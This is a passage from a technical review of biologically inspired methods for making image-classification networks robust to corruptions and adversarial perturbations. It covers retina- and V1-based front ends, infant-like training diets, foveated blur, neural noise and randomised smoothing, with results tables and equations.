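Replacing the VOneBlock with filters that are not based on the macaque data directly tests whether those data are necessary. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) used the wavelet scattering transform, which applies oriented filters at several scales, takes the size of their outputs and averages it locally. They added Gaussian noise of a fixed strength to the result and trained a small convolutional network on it, using CIFAR-10. Their attacks had L-infinity size 8/255, which is standard for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where chance is 10%.

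| Model | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VOneBlock with V1 noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training, no front end | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

AutoAttack usually finds more errors than projected gradient descent alone, but here it found fewer in both noisy networks, even though Su and Kempe used its version for randomized models. An attacker could choose the more effective attack, so the lower of the two scores is the better estimate of robustness. By that measure, the VOneBlock does no better than guessing, the wavelets reach about 21% and adversarial training reaches 26%.

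The wavelets outperform a front end tuned to monkey neurons, but they are close mathematical relatives of Gabor filters, so the result is stronger evidence against the need for V1's particular parameter values than against oriented filters. The choice of filter does matter, because when Su and Kempe put fixed random filters in front of V1 noise, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 0.07%. The comparison may also be unfair to the VOneBlock, because Su and Kempe used its default settings on CIFAR-10 images, which are one-seventh as wide as the ImageNet images it was designed for. The wavelet output also had only 8 by 8 positions, versus the VOneBlock's 32 by 32, and the extra averaging may have helped the wavelets.

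### Adding the retina

The VOneBlock applies V1's filters directly to the pixels, but real V1 neurons receive signals that the retina and thalamus have already processed. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) modelled this earlier processing in a fixed RetinaBlock. They call a network with only the RetinaBlock a RetinaNet, and one with both blocks an EVNet (Early Vision Network).

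The RetinaBlock begins with light adaptation, which compares each pixel with the mean brightness $\bar{x}$ of the area around it:

$$x_{LA}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

If the light falling on a scene doubles, *x* and $\bar{x}$ both double and the output stays the same. Next, a difference-of-Gaussians filter subtracts a broad average from a narrow one, like the retinal cells that respond to a spot brighter or darker than its surroundings:

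$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right)-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. The filter responds weakly to uniform areas, where centre and surround nearly cancel, and to detail finer than its centre, which the centre averages out.

The final step is contrast normalisation:

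$$x_{CN}=\frac{x_{DoG}}{c_{50}+\sqrt{x_{DoG}^2 * w_{CN}}}$$

The square root is the local contrast, computed by averaging the squared filter outputs under a Gaussian window $w_{CN}$. This division is a form of divisive normalisation, a computation found in many brain areas, in which each neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of nearby neurons. With the constant $c_{50}$ at 0.3, as in the RetinaBlock, an output of 0.6 in a region with contrast 0.6 becomes 0.67. If both fall tenfold to 0.06, the result is 0.17, only a fourfold drop.

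The RetinaBlock has three colour channels, modelled on the retina's midget cells, and one colourless channel, modelled on its parasol cells. In the 2024 version, only the parasol channel has contrast normalisation. Piper and colleagues trained the networks without noise on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 categories, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet-C, its corrupted version. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the columns for corrupted images show the average over the 15 corruptions.

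| Front end | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, corrupted | VGG16, clean | VGG16, corrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58.0 | 22.0 | 45.1 | 16.8 |
| VOneBlock | 57.4 | 24.3 | 43.1 | 17.3 |
| RetinaBlock | 57.6 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 19.1 |
| Both | 55.7 | 26.0 | 43.6 | 20.4 |

Piper and colleagues report relative gains of about 18% for ResNet18 and 21% for VGG16 from using both blocks, which amount to about four percentage points each. The benefit depended on the back end. The VOneBlock alone added about two points to ResNet18 but only half a point to VGG16, and the full EVNet's gain on blur was its smallest for ResNet18 but its largest for VGG16.

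Normalisation may also help later in the system. Piper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which divisive normalisation in the V1 stage improved robustness to corruptions and the match with V1 responses. Their own 2024 results cannot isolate the effect of normalisation, because they always tested the RetinaBlock as a whole.

### Full-size photographs

In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) rebuilt EVNet for full-size ImageNet photographs. They added noise, normalised contrast in all channels and tuned the retinal stage until its average response properties matched measurements from the thalamus. All the networks in the table have a ResNet-50 back end, and the scores are percentage accuracy. The column for changed styles gives the average over five test sets of drawings, cartoons and similar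 images.

| Model | Clean | Corruptions | Changed styles | Attack of size 1/255 | Attack of size 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 33.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| EVNet | 70.4 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 3.0 |

The retinal stage helps on every kind of unfamiliar input in the table, but it lowers clean accuracy by another 2.5 points. The gains against attacks nearly vanish at a perturbation size of 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 31.3% across twelve attacks of different sizes and norms, while EVNet averaged 28.3%.

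On Tiny ImageNet-C, EVNet improved accuracy on all four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Some of these gains disappeared on full-size photographs. Accuracy under weather corruptions fell from 36.1% for ResNet-50 to 32.6% for VOneNet and 30.6% for EVNet, while accuracy under noise rose from 29.2% to 35.9% and 39.6%, respectively.

Piper and colleagues (2025) also trained the networks with PRIME, a data augmentation method that randomly transforms the training images. PRIME alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images to 52.6% without lowering its accuracy on clean images. Adding the EVNet front end raised accuracy on corrupted images only to 53.2% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.0% to 72.0%. The front end helped much more against attacks, raising average accuracy from 14.3% to 30.7%.

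Removing contrast normalisation from the full-size EVNet hardly changed its scores. Removing the VOneBlock raised accuracy on corruptions from 41.9% to 42.7% and also improved clean accuracy, but lowered accuracy on a reduced set of weak attacks by two points. The V1 stage that began this line of research therefore adds almost nothing once a noisy retinal stage is in place.

Piper and colleagues also found gains with two other back ends, EfficientNet-B0 and CORnet-Z, but both are convolutional networks.

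Keeping the filters fixed may be important. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a front end based on the electrical connections between neighbouring retinal cells. Its advantage under attack disappeared when gradients could pass into the front end during training. Even if gradients are blocked during training, an attacker who knows the fixed filters can compute gradients through them, as Dapello and colleagues did with the VOneBlock. A defence that relied on blocking the attacker's gradients would therefore only be masking them.

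### Sparse contrast for driving at night

Retinal filtering can also preprocess input for networks that do more than label whole images. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, tested it on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. They trained networks on street scenes in ordinary conditions and tested them on scenes at night and in bad weather.

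Their front end has no trainable parameters. It first keeps the red, green and blue channels or converts them into brightness or opposing colours, such as red against green. It then blurs the result *d* times, usually five, and subtracts the average of the blurred versions from the original:

$$z=y^{(0)}-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}y^{(i)}$$

Here $y^{(0)}$ is the image after the colour step and $y^{(i)}$ is the same image after *i* rounds of blurring. Smooth areas such as sky end up close to zero and edges stand out. An optional last step sets the smallest values to exactly zero, which makes the representation sparse. Removing 60 to 70% of these values at test time had little effect on the performance of networks trained on the full contrast images, while removing the same share of values from ordinary colour images steadily reduced performance. A camera that computed contrast on its sensor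 could therefore transmit less data.

The front end's effect on robustness depended on the network. Stracke and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect. On a test set that combines night, fog, rain and snow, the best version of the front end raised the score from 23.6% to 34.6% for DeepLabv3+, from 42.1% to 46.8% for Mask2Former and from 25.7% to 29.2% for UPerNet. It lowered the score from 41.1% to 38.9% for SegFormer, which has a transformer back end, and from 72.0% to 68.4% for InternImage, the strongest network tested. Gains on weaker networks are therefore not a reliable guide to the front end's value for stronger ones. The front end may duplicate something that stronger networks already learn, or discard colour and brightness information that they can use.

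### Biology or spatial frequency?

Noise mostly adds fine detail to an image, so a front end could help simply by filtering out high spatial frequencies, as an ordinary blur does. If this filtering explained all the gains, the front end's resemblance to V1 would be incidental.

The results on corruptions fit this explanation well. VOneNet improves accuracy on images with noise or pixelation but reduces it on images with fog or altered contrast, where the changes are coarser. Removing VOneNet's high-frequency filters also improved its accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with noise or blur. In the full-size EVNet, the difference-of-Gaussians filters can replace the V1 stage without reducing accuracy on corrupted images. Piper and colleagues (2025) credit those filters with reducing high-frequency noise.

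Filtering explains robustness to attack less well. Removing the high-frequency filters from VOneNet made it easier to attack, while removing the injected noise eliminated most of its advantage. Frequency also cannot easily explain why simple cells matter so much for corruptions, since complex cells cover the same range. The sparse contrast front end subtracts coarse variations and keeps fine detail, the opposite of a blur, yet it helps several networks at night. The frequencies a network should ignore seem to depend on what has changed in the image.

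Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, make the strongest case for biological detail. They trained two noise-free VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet, sampling one network's Gabor filters from distributions measured in macaque V1 and the other's uniformly from the same range. The first network was more accurate than the second on all 15 corruptions. It averaged 23.9% across them, compared with 21.8% for the uniform version and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet18, so Gabor filters without V1's statistics gave no benefit on average in this experiment.

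Barbulescu and colleagues found an absolute difference of about two points between the two versions, which they report as a relative drop of 8.72%. Dapello and colleagues found a 1.1-point loss with uniform sampling, so the experiments conflict less than they seem to. They also used different image sizes and back ends, and only Dapello and colleagues included noise.

Barbulescu and colleagues reject the explanation based on blurring because the biological and uniform versions contain similar numbers of high-frequency filters, and because the biological version is slightly better on clean images. But the number of filters does not determine how much the back end relies on them. When the team estimated the influence of each group of filters from its size, activity and trained weights, the uniform version relied most on small filters with very high frequencies, and the biological version on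 larger filters with somewhat lower frequencies. Matching V1 may therefore have helped by making the network rely more on coarser detail. Comparing the biological filters with a plain blur that passes the same frequencies in the same proportions would test this more directly than changing how the filters are sampled.

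## Training on images as infants and the fovea see them

VOneNet and similar networks filter every image, both during training and afterwards. Another way to imitate human vision is to change only the training images, so that they resemble what people see. A newborn's vision is blurred, pale and low in contrast, and takes years to reach adult quality. Even adults see sharply only at the centre of gaze, where the image falls on the fovea, a small patch of the retina that covers less than 1% of the visual field. Ordinary training uses images that are sharp across the whole frame and fully coloured from the start. Researchers hoped that degraded images would teach networks to rely less on fine texture and more on overall shape, which noise and small perturbations disturb less.

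### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the standard test of whether a viewer relies on shape or texture. Each test image combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin, and the viewer chooses among 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape choices among all choices that match either cue:

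$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias is the share of choices that follow an image's shape rather than its texture, ignoring images on which the viewer picks neither. Adults score about 0.96, four-year-olds about 0.90 and most networks between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). A high score does not mean that a network is good at recognising shapes, because one that chose the shape 18 times in 100, the texture twice and something else 80 times would still score 0.9.

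### Cataracts and early blur

The idea of starting with blurred images came from studies of children born with cataracts. By the time surgeons remove the cataracts, the eyes have matured, so these children begin with sharper vision than a newborn has. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that such children can later tell faces apart by their individual features but miss changes in how features are arranged. They also have unusual difficulty recognising pictures without colour. One explanation is that early blur teaches the visual system to combine information over large areas, and these children missed that stage. But they also missed months of patterned vision, which alone could have caused the deficits.

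Vogelsang and colleagues tested the blur explanation on a convolutional network in 2018. Training that began with heavily blurred images gave better accuracy, combined over all levels of test blur, than training that began with sharp ones. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) describes the experiment but has a title that contradicts the result, and Achille and colleagues argued in 2018 that blur early in training permanently lowers a network's accuracy.

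Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, found that reducing blur over the course of training lowered error on corrupted images but raised it on clean ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The first 13 epochs used strong blur, the next 27 used half as much, and the last 160 used mostly sharp images. Average error on corrupted images fell from 24.6% to 17.6%, while error on clean images rose from 5.4% to 6.6%. The success rate of projected gradient descent, an adversarial attack, at size 2/255 fell only from 54.3% to 50.4%. For a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet categories, error fell by 2.8 points on corrupted images but rose by 5.0 points on clean ones.

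The infant-like order may have contributed little to these results. To stop the network forgetting what it had learned from blurred images, Raj and Gandhi kept mixing them in, so about 20% of the images in the last 160 epochs were still blurred. When they blurred 20% of the images throughout training, with no schedule, error on corrupted images was 18.0%, almost as low as with the schedule, and error on clean images was lower. When they went straight from blurred images to sharp ones and mixed no blurred images back in, error on corrupted images was 23.5%, close to that of ordinary training.

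### The developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues argued that blur is only one part of infant vision. Their developmental visual diet (DVD) imitates the growth of sharpness, contrast sensitivity (the ability to see faint differences between light and dark) and colour sensitivity. They collected published measurements of all three from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. Each training epoch corresponds to an age *t* in months, and the curves determine how the program alters the images at that age.

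For acuity, the program blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of width

$$\sigma=\frac{w}{750\,x}$$

Here *x* is visual acuity, written as a fraction, and *w* is the image width in pixels. A newborn's acuity is about 20/600, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600 feet. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at birth and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity.

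For contrast, the program uses a Fourier transform to split the image into striped patterns of different spatial frequencies. It deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold, then reassembles the image. The threshold is

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, scaled so that the adult value is 1. For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the image with the original, using colour sensitivity $S_t$ as the weight:

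$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}}+S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

Three hyperparameters, settings that the researchers choose before training, control the schedule:

- **α** is the number of months that pass in each epoch. All the networks trained for 300 epochs, so with α = 1 a network reaches age 25 at the very end, and with α = 4 it gets there after 75 epochs.
- **β** sets the contrast threshold at birth. A higher value hides more of the image.
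- **λ** is the age in months after which the threshold starts to fall faster than contrast sensitivity alone would lower it. A higher value keeps faint patterns hidden for longer.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations on a small dataset and selected three. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape bias and DVD-B balances the two. They then trained a ResNet-50 with each combination on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

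| Network | α | β | λ | Shape bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control, ordinary images | – | – | – | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.90 |

DVD-P was also slightly more accurate than the control on ordinary photographs (65.0% vs. 63.0%). DVD-B was 4.3 points less accurate than the control, at about 58.7%. DVD-S, at the other end of the trade-off, reached the shape bias of a four-year-old. The DVD-B settings also raised shape bias substantially in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

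### Hidden shapes, corruptions and attacks

IllusionBench is a better test of shape recognition. Each of its 6,874 images shows a scene arranged to form one of 16 shapes, such as a cat or a guitar. Lu and colleagues tested the ImageNet-trained versions of their networks on it. DVD-S named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the images, DVD-P in 16.4% and the control in 8.7%. DVD-S named the scene in 20.1%, while most other models did so in about 60%.

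DVD-S also outperformed three multimodal models, which accept both images and text: Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.2%, GPT-4o 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced by far more capable ones, so the scores do not show that DVD-S outperforms current models. The comparison was also somewhat unfair. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted the multimodal models to look for the shape, but in the prompt given in their methods they ask only for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a model that answered with the scenery was following the prompt.

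More recent evidence suggests that networks still have trouble with outlines. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) describes an experiment, led by the neuroscientist Biyu He, that compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 altered pictures. Every network did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object. When the researchers filled the outlines of animals with small crosses, most networks gave answers such as "chain mail" or "crossword". The experiment did not repeat the IllusionBench comparison, so it does not show how the newest multimodal models would score on it.

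On images with severe noise, blur or bad weather, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the control, and on images with severe quality defects such as missing pixels it was three to four times as accurate. As blur increased, its accuracy also fell at about the same rate as people's. But DVD-B had trained on blurred images, so the gains on noise and weather are better evidence that the training helps with unfamiliar degradations.

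The results against adversarial attacks are weaker than they look. Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 (the L-infinity limit), which is a quarter of one brightness level and about a sixteenth of the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Lu and colleagues also report gains against "black-box attacks", but these consist of random noise and are closer to common corruptions than to adversarial attacks. Adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient-based attacks, but they did worse than DVD-B on noise and most other degradations and took 4.6 times as long to train.

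### Contrast, blur and order

Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three abilities to find out which part of the diet mattered. Contrast development alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone, 0.44 for acuity and colour together, and 0.85 for the complete diet in this experiment. Contrast also contributed most to robustness against corruptions and attacks. They trained only one network for each combination, but the gap between contrast and acuity is large.

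Fine detail may still matter. In most photographs the finest patterns have very little power, so the contrast threshold deletes many of them, as a blur would. Unlike a blur, it keeps strong fine patterns and deletes weak coarse ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. The advantage of the contrast step may therefore come from which coarse and fine patterns it keeps, rather than from removing more of either.

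Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same range of degradations in random order. Its shape bias stayed below that of the chronological network after a simulated age of 20 months. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of order on networks that learned from unlabelled videos. When they varied only colour, the mean corruption error was 84.8% for a grey-to-colour schedule, 87.3% for a shuffled one, 94.1% for colour-to-grey and 90.8% for full colour throughout.

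Order therefore seems to matter somewhat, contrary to what Raj and Gandhi's results with constant blur suggest. But a chronological schedule ends with normal images, like those in the tests of shape bias and clean accuracy, whereas a shuffled one includes degraded images until the last epoch. Some of the chronological schedule's advantage may come from ending with normal images rather than from starting with degraded ones. In Cai and colleagues' colour experiment, the shuffled schedule still produced 3.5 of the 6.0 points of improvement over full colour.

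### Sharp only at the centre of gaze

Foveation, the loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze, degrades part of every image throughout life. Networks that imitate it usually process the image at test time too, and combine several fixations, or points of gaze. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tried two versions:

- **Retinal fixations** resample the image so that pixels are dense around the fixation point and sparse further away, like the light-sensitive cells of the retina.
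- **Cortical fixations** take four crops around the point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, and shrink them all to 40 pixels. Separate branches of the network process the crops, which imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in V1.

Both versions use five preset fixation points and average the network's outputs across them. Retinal fixations raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.5% to 62.9%, while cortical fixations lowered it to 56.3%. Against attacks of size up to 0.02 (about five brightness levels), the two methods were 0 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the best undefended network. They gave no significant benefit against larger attacks, and on CIFAR-10 they were less robust than adversarial training. Most of the attacks used five steps of projected gradient descent, and most of the experiments used only ten ImageNet categories. Resampling the image evenly did not help, so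 the gain from retinal fixations seems to come from the uneven sampling.

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the pixels in place and blurred them instead. Their transform, R-Blur, works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Measure each pixel's distance from the fixation point, $e=\max(|x-x_f|,|y-y_f|)/W$, where *W* is the width of the visual field.
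3. Make a colour copy and a grey copy, and blur every pixel of each with a filter of width $\sigma=0.05\,W\,(1-D(e))$. *D* is an estimate of acuity at that distance, with separate curves for colour and grey vision.
4. Mix the two copies, giving the colour copy more weight near the fixation point and the grey copy more weight further away.

During training, the fixation points are random. At test time, a second network predicts five places where a person would look, and the classifier averages its outputs over them. Shah and Raj attacked the networks with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size. The L-infinity limits on the change to each pixel value ranged from 0.002 to 0.008, or about half a brightness level to two levels. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, and the last column also includes L2 attacks.

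| Model | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified ResNet | 70.3 | 33.6 | 0.1 |
| Average over five rotated and shifted copies | 68.3 | 30.8 | 2.0 |
| Retinal fixations of Reddy and colleagues | 67.7 | 32.5 | 2.2 |
| VOneBlock | 68.7 | 35.8 | 11.9 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

The benefit of retinal fixations almost disappeared in this evaluation on all 1,000 categories. The method scored 2.2%, hardly better than averaging over copies unrelated to the retina. R-Blur was more robust to attack than the other brain-inspired methods and had the best accuracy on corrupted images, even though Shah and Raj left Gaussian blur and noise out of the corruptions because R-Blur applies both. But adversarial training was slightly more accurate on clean images and two and a half times as accurate under attack.

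The noise added during training contributed more to R-Blur's robustness to attack than foveation did. When Shah and Raj removed the components one at a time, removing the noise reduced robustness most, followed by the uneven blur, the use of several fixations and the fading of colour. The unevenness of the blur does help, because blurring the whole image equally gave only a slight benefit and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Shah and Raj also computed certified accuracy, the share of images on which a statistical test guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation up to a given size can change a correct answer. R-Blur trained without noise kept more than half the certified accuracy of the full version.

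Shah and Raj checked for gradient masking by running up to 100 attack steps, averaging gradients and substituting a simpler gradient for the blur. None of these changes made the attack substantially stronger. However, they chose the fixation points using the original images and did not change them during the attack. A deployed system would have only the altered image, so an attacker could also try to move its gaze to an uninformative place. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of fixation point. When Shah and Raj counted an ImageNet photograph as correct if any of 49 fixation points gave the right answer, clean accuracy rose by about ten points. No real system could reliably match that score, because it would need to know the answer to choose the right point.

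### Does shape bias cause robustness?

The belief that shape bias makes networks robust goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which introduced the cue-conflict test. The paper reports that adding photographs repainted in random artistic styles to the training set raised shape bias and lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. Repainting destroys the original texture but leaves the shape, so the gain in robustness seemed to come from relying on shape.

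But repainting also exposes the network to much more varied images, which could improve robustness directly. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these explanations and found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness to corruptions. They concluded that the variation in style produced the robustness and that shape bias was a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) describes another experiment, which preserved shape and suppressed texture in the training images and also found no clear causal link.

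Robustness mostly increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, but so did both shape bias and the time each network spent on degraded images, so these networks cannot show whether shape bias caused the robustness. Other results from the same work show that the two do not always occur together. The adversarially trained networks resisted gradient-based attacks although their shape bias was well below the human range. A network trained on repainted photographs had a high shape bias but found only 14.3% of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench.

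Cai and colleagues' results also show that a network can become more robust to image corruptions without getting better at recognizing silhouettes. When they trained a ResNet on video from a camera worn by a child, infant-like training reduced its mean corruption error on ImageNet photographs from 71.3% to 64.8% and raised its shape bias from 0.41 to 0.45. But its accuracy on plain silhouettes fell from 54.4% to 41.1%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the silhouette test had only three categories.

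## Random variability in neural responses

In both VOneNet and R-Blur, the added noise protected against attacks more than the filters or blur did. Real neurons are noisy too, and neuroscientists still debate whether this noise is useful. In artificial networks, noise gives some protection against very small perturbations, but it can also make a network look more robust than it is. The protection comes mostly from what the later layers learn from the noise during training.

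### How neurons vary

A visual neuron rarely fires the same number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. *State dependence of stimulus-induced variability tuning in macaque MT* reports that the ratio of variance to mean in a motion-processing area of the monkey brain averaged 1.02 in alert animals and 1.82 under anaesthesia, but very few neurons had a ratio of exactly 1.

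Neurons also share some of this variability. If one fires more than usual, others often do too. The noise correlation of two neurons is the correlation between their spike counts over repetitions of the same stimulus. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015), in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, measured it in 22,705 pairs of neurons in the V1 of anaesthetised cats. It was weaker between neurons that were far apart or preferred different stimuli, and stronger at high firing rates. According to Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, two fluctuations explain most of the shared part:

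$$r_i = g\,f_i(s) + a\,h_i + \text{independent noise}$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is neuron *i*'s drive from stimulus *s*. The gain *g* scales this drive equally in all neurons, while the offset *a* affects each neuron to a different degree, $h_i$. Both *g* and *a* change between presentations of the stimulus.

Shared variability also depends on the animal's state. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from mice that repeatedly watched the same 30-second film. In a brain state associated with arousal, neurons fired about 8% more and their activity was about 37% less correlated. VOneNet gives every unit independent noise, so it leaves out shared variability.

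### How noise hides a small change

At VOneNet's average response of 0.324 spikes, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57 spikes. Suppose a change is detectable once it equals one standard deviation, which would let an observer tell an attacked response from a clean one 69% of the time. To be detectable, an attack would have to change a single unit's response by 0.57 spikes, or 1.8 times its average.

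Later layers can pool many units, however. If an attack shifts each of *N* units by Δ, the shifts add up to *N*Δ, while the independent noise adds up to only $\sqrt{N}\sigma$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

$$d' = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

If every pair of units instead has a noise correlation ρ, part of the noise never averages out, and the shift needed for $d'=1$ becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

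The table gives the shift required per unit, in spikes, if all units have the average response and shift in the same direction. The last row is for a population of approximately the size of VOneNet's front end.

| Units pooled | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0057 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 million | 0.00045 | 0.18 |

Independent noise therefore hides very little from an observer who pools the whole layer and knows what change to look for. Correlated noise hides a shift 400 times larger, but only because this shift has the same pattern as the noise. If the attack raised half the units and lowered the other half, an observer could cancel the shared noise by subtracting one half from the other, and could then detect a slightly smaller attack than with independent noise.

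Noise that hides an attack can also hide the difference between two objects, if that difference has the same pattern. Neuroscientists disagree about how far this limits real brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded about 330 neurons at a time in mouse V1 and extrapolated to larger populations. They predicted that information about a pattern's direction of motion levels off, with tens of thousands of neurons carrying 95% of it. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of roughly 20,000 neurons per mouse and found no such ceiling. They used the formula

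$$I_N=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|f'|^2\cos^2\theta_i}{\lambda_i}$$

where $|f'|$ is the size of the change in mean activity when the stimulus changes slightly, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the noise along its *i*-th independent direction, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that direction and the change. A large $\lambda_i$ does little damage if the angle is near 90°. Moosavi and colleagues found that the largest fluctuations reduced the information but were not aligned closely enough with the signal to cap it.

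### What training with noise teaches

Training a network with noise can make it more robust even after the noise is removed. Suppose a later layer chooses between two categories using a weighted sum of responses, $\sum_i w_i r_i$. If each response has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the L2 norm of the weights. For the layer to answer correctly in 99% of noisy presentations, the mean of the sum must be at least 2.33 standard deviations from the decision boundary, on the correct side.

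A change of L2 size ε in the responses moves the sum by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so to overcome that margin an attack must change the responses by at least 2.33σ, or about 1.3 spikes, in L2 size. Nothing comparable keeps an ordinary network's responses away from the boundary. But the 1.3 spikes are a total for the entire layer, and an attack can spread them over 1.6 million responses, which may be why noise helps mainly against small attacks.

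In this simple case, noise at test time does not improve robustness, because the most common answer changes at the same perturbation size with or without it. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, so the noise may help, but it may also just make the attacker's gradients less reliable.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a similar argument into a guarantee for a whole network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no perturbation with an L2 size below *R* can change that label, where

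$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each probability into a score measured in standard deviations. A perturbation of size *r* shifts the distribution of noisy images by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the first label's score by *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, so the two scores are equal when *r* = *R*.

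For example, if σ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01, the radius is 1.16. By comparison, RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 per pixel value allows an L2 change of up to about 6.1 on a standard 224-by-224 image.

The formula does not cover VOneNet as built, because it adds noise after the V1 filters, the noise varies with the filters' responses, and the output comes from one noisy pass instead of a vote over several.

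### Noise in vision and hearing

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, tested whether VOneNet's noise needs to match V1's variability to make the network robust. They replaced its Poisson-like noise, whose variance rises with a unit's mean response, with Gaussian noise of the same strength in every unit. The new network was only marginally less robust to attack, so the variance does not need to rise with the mean.

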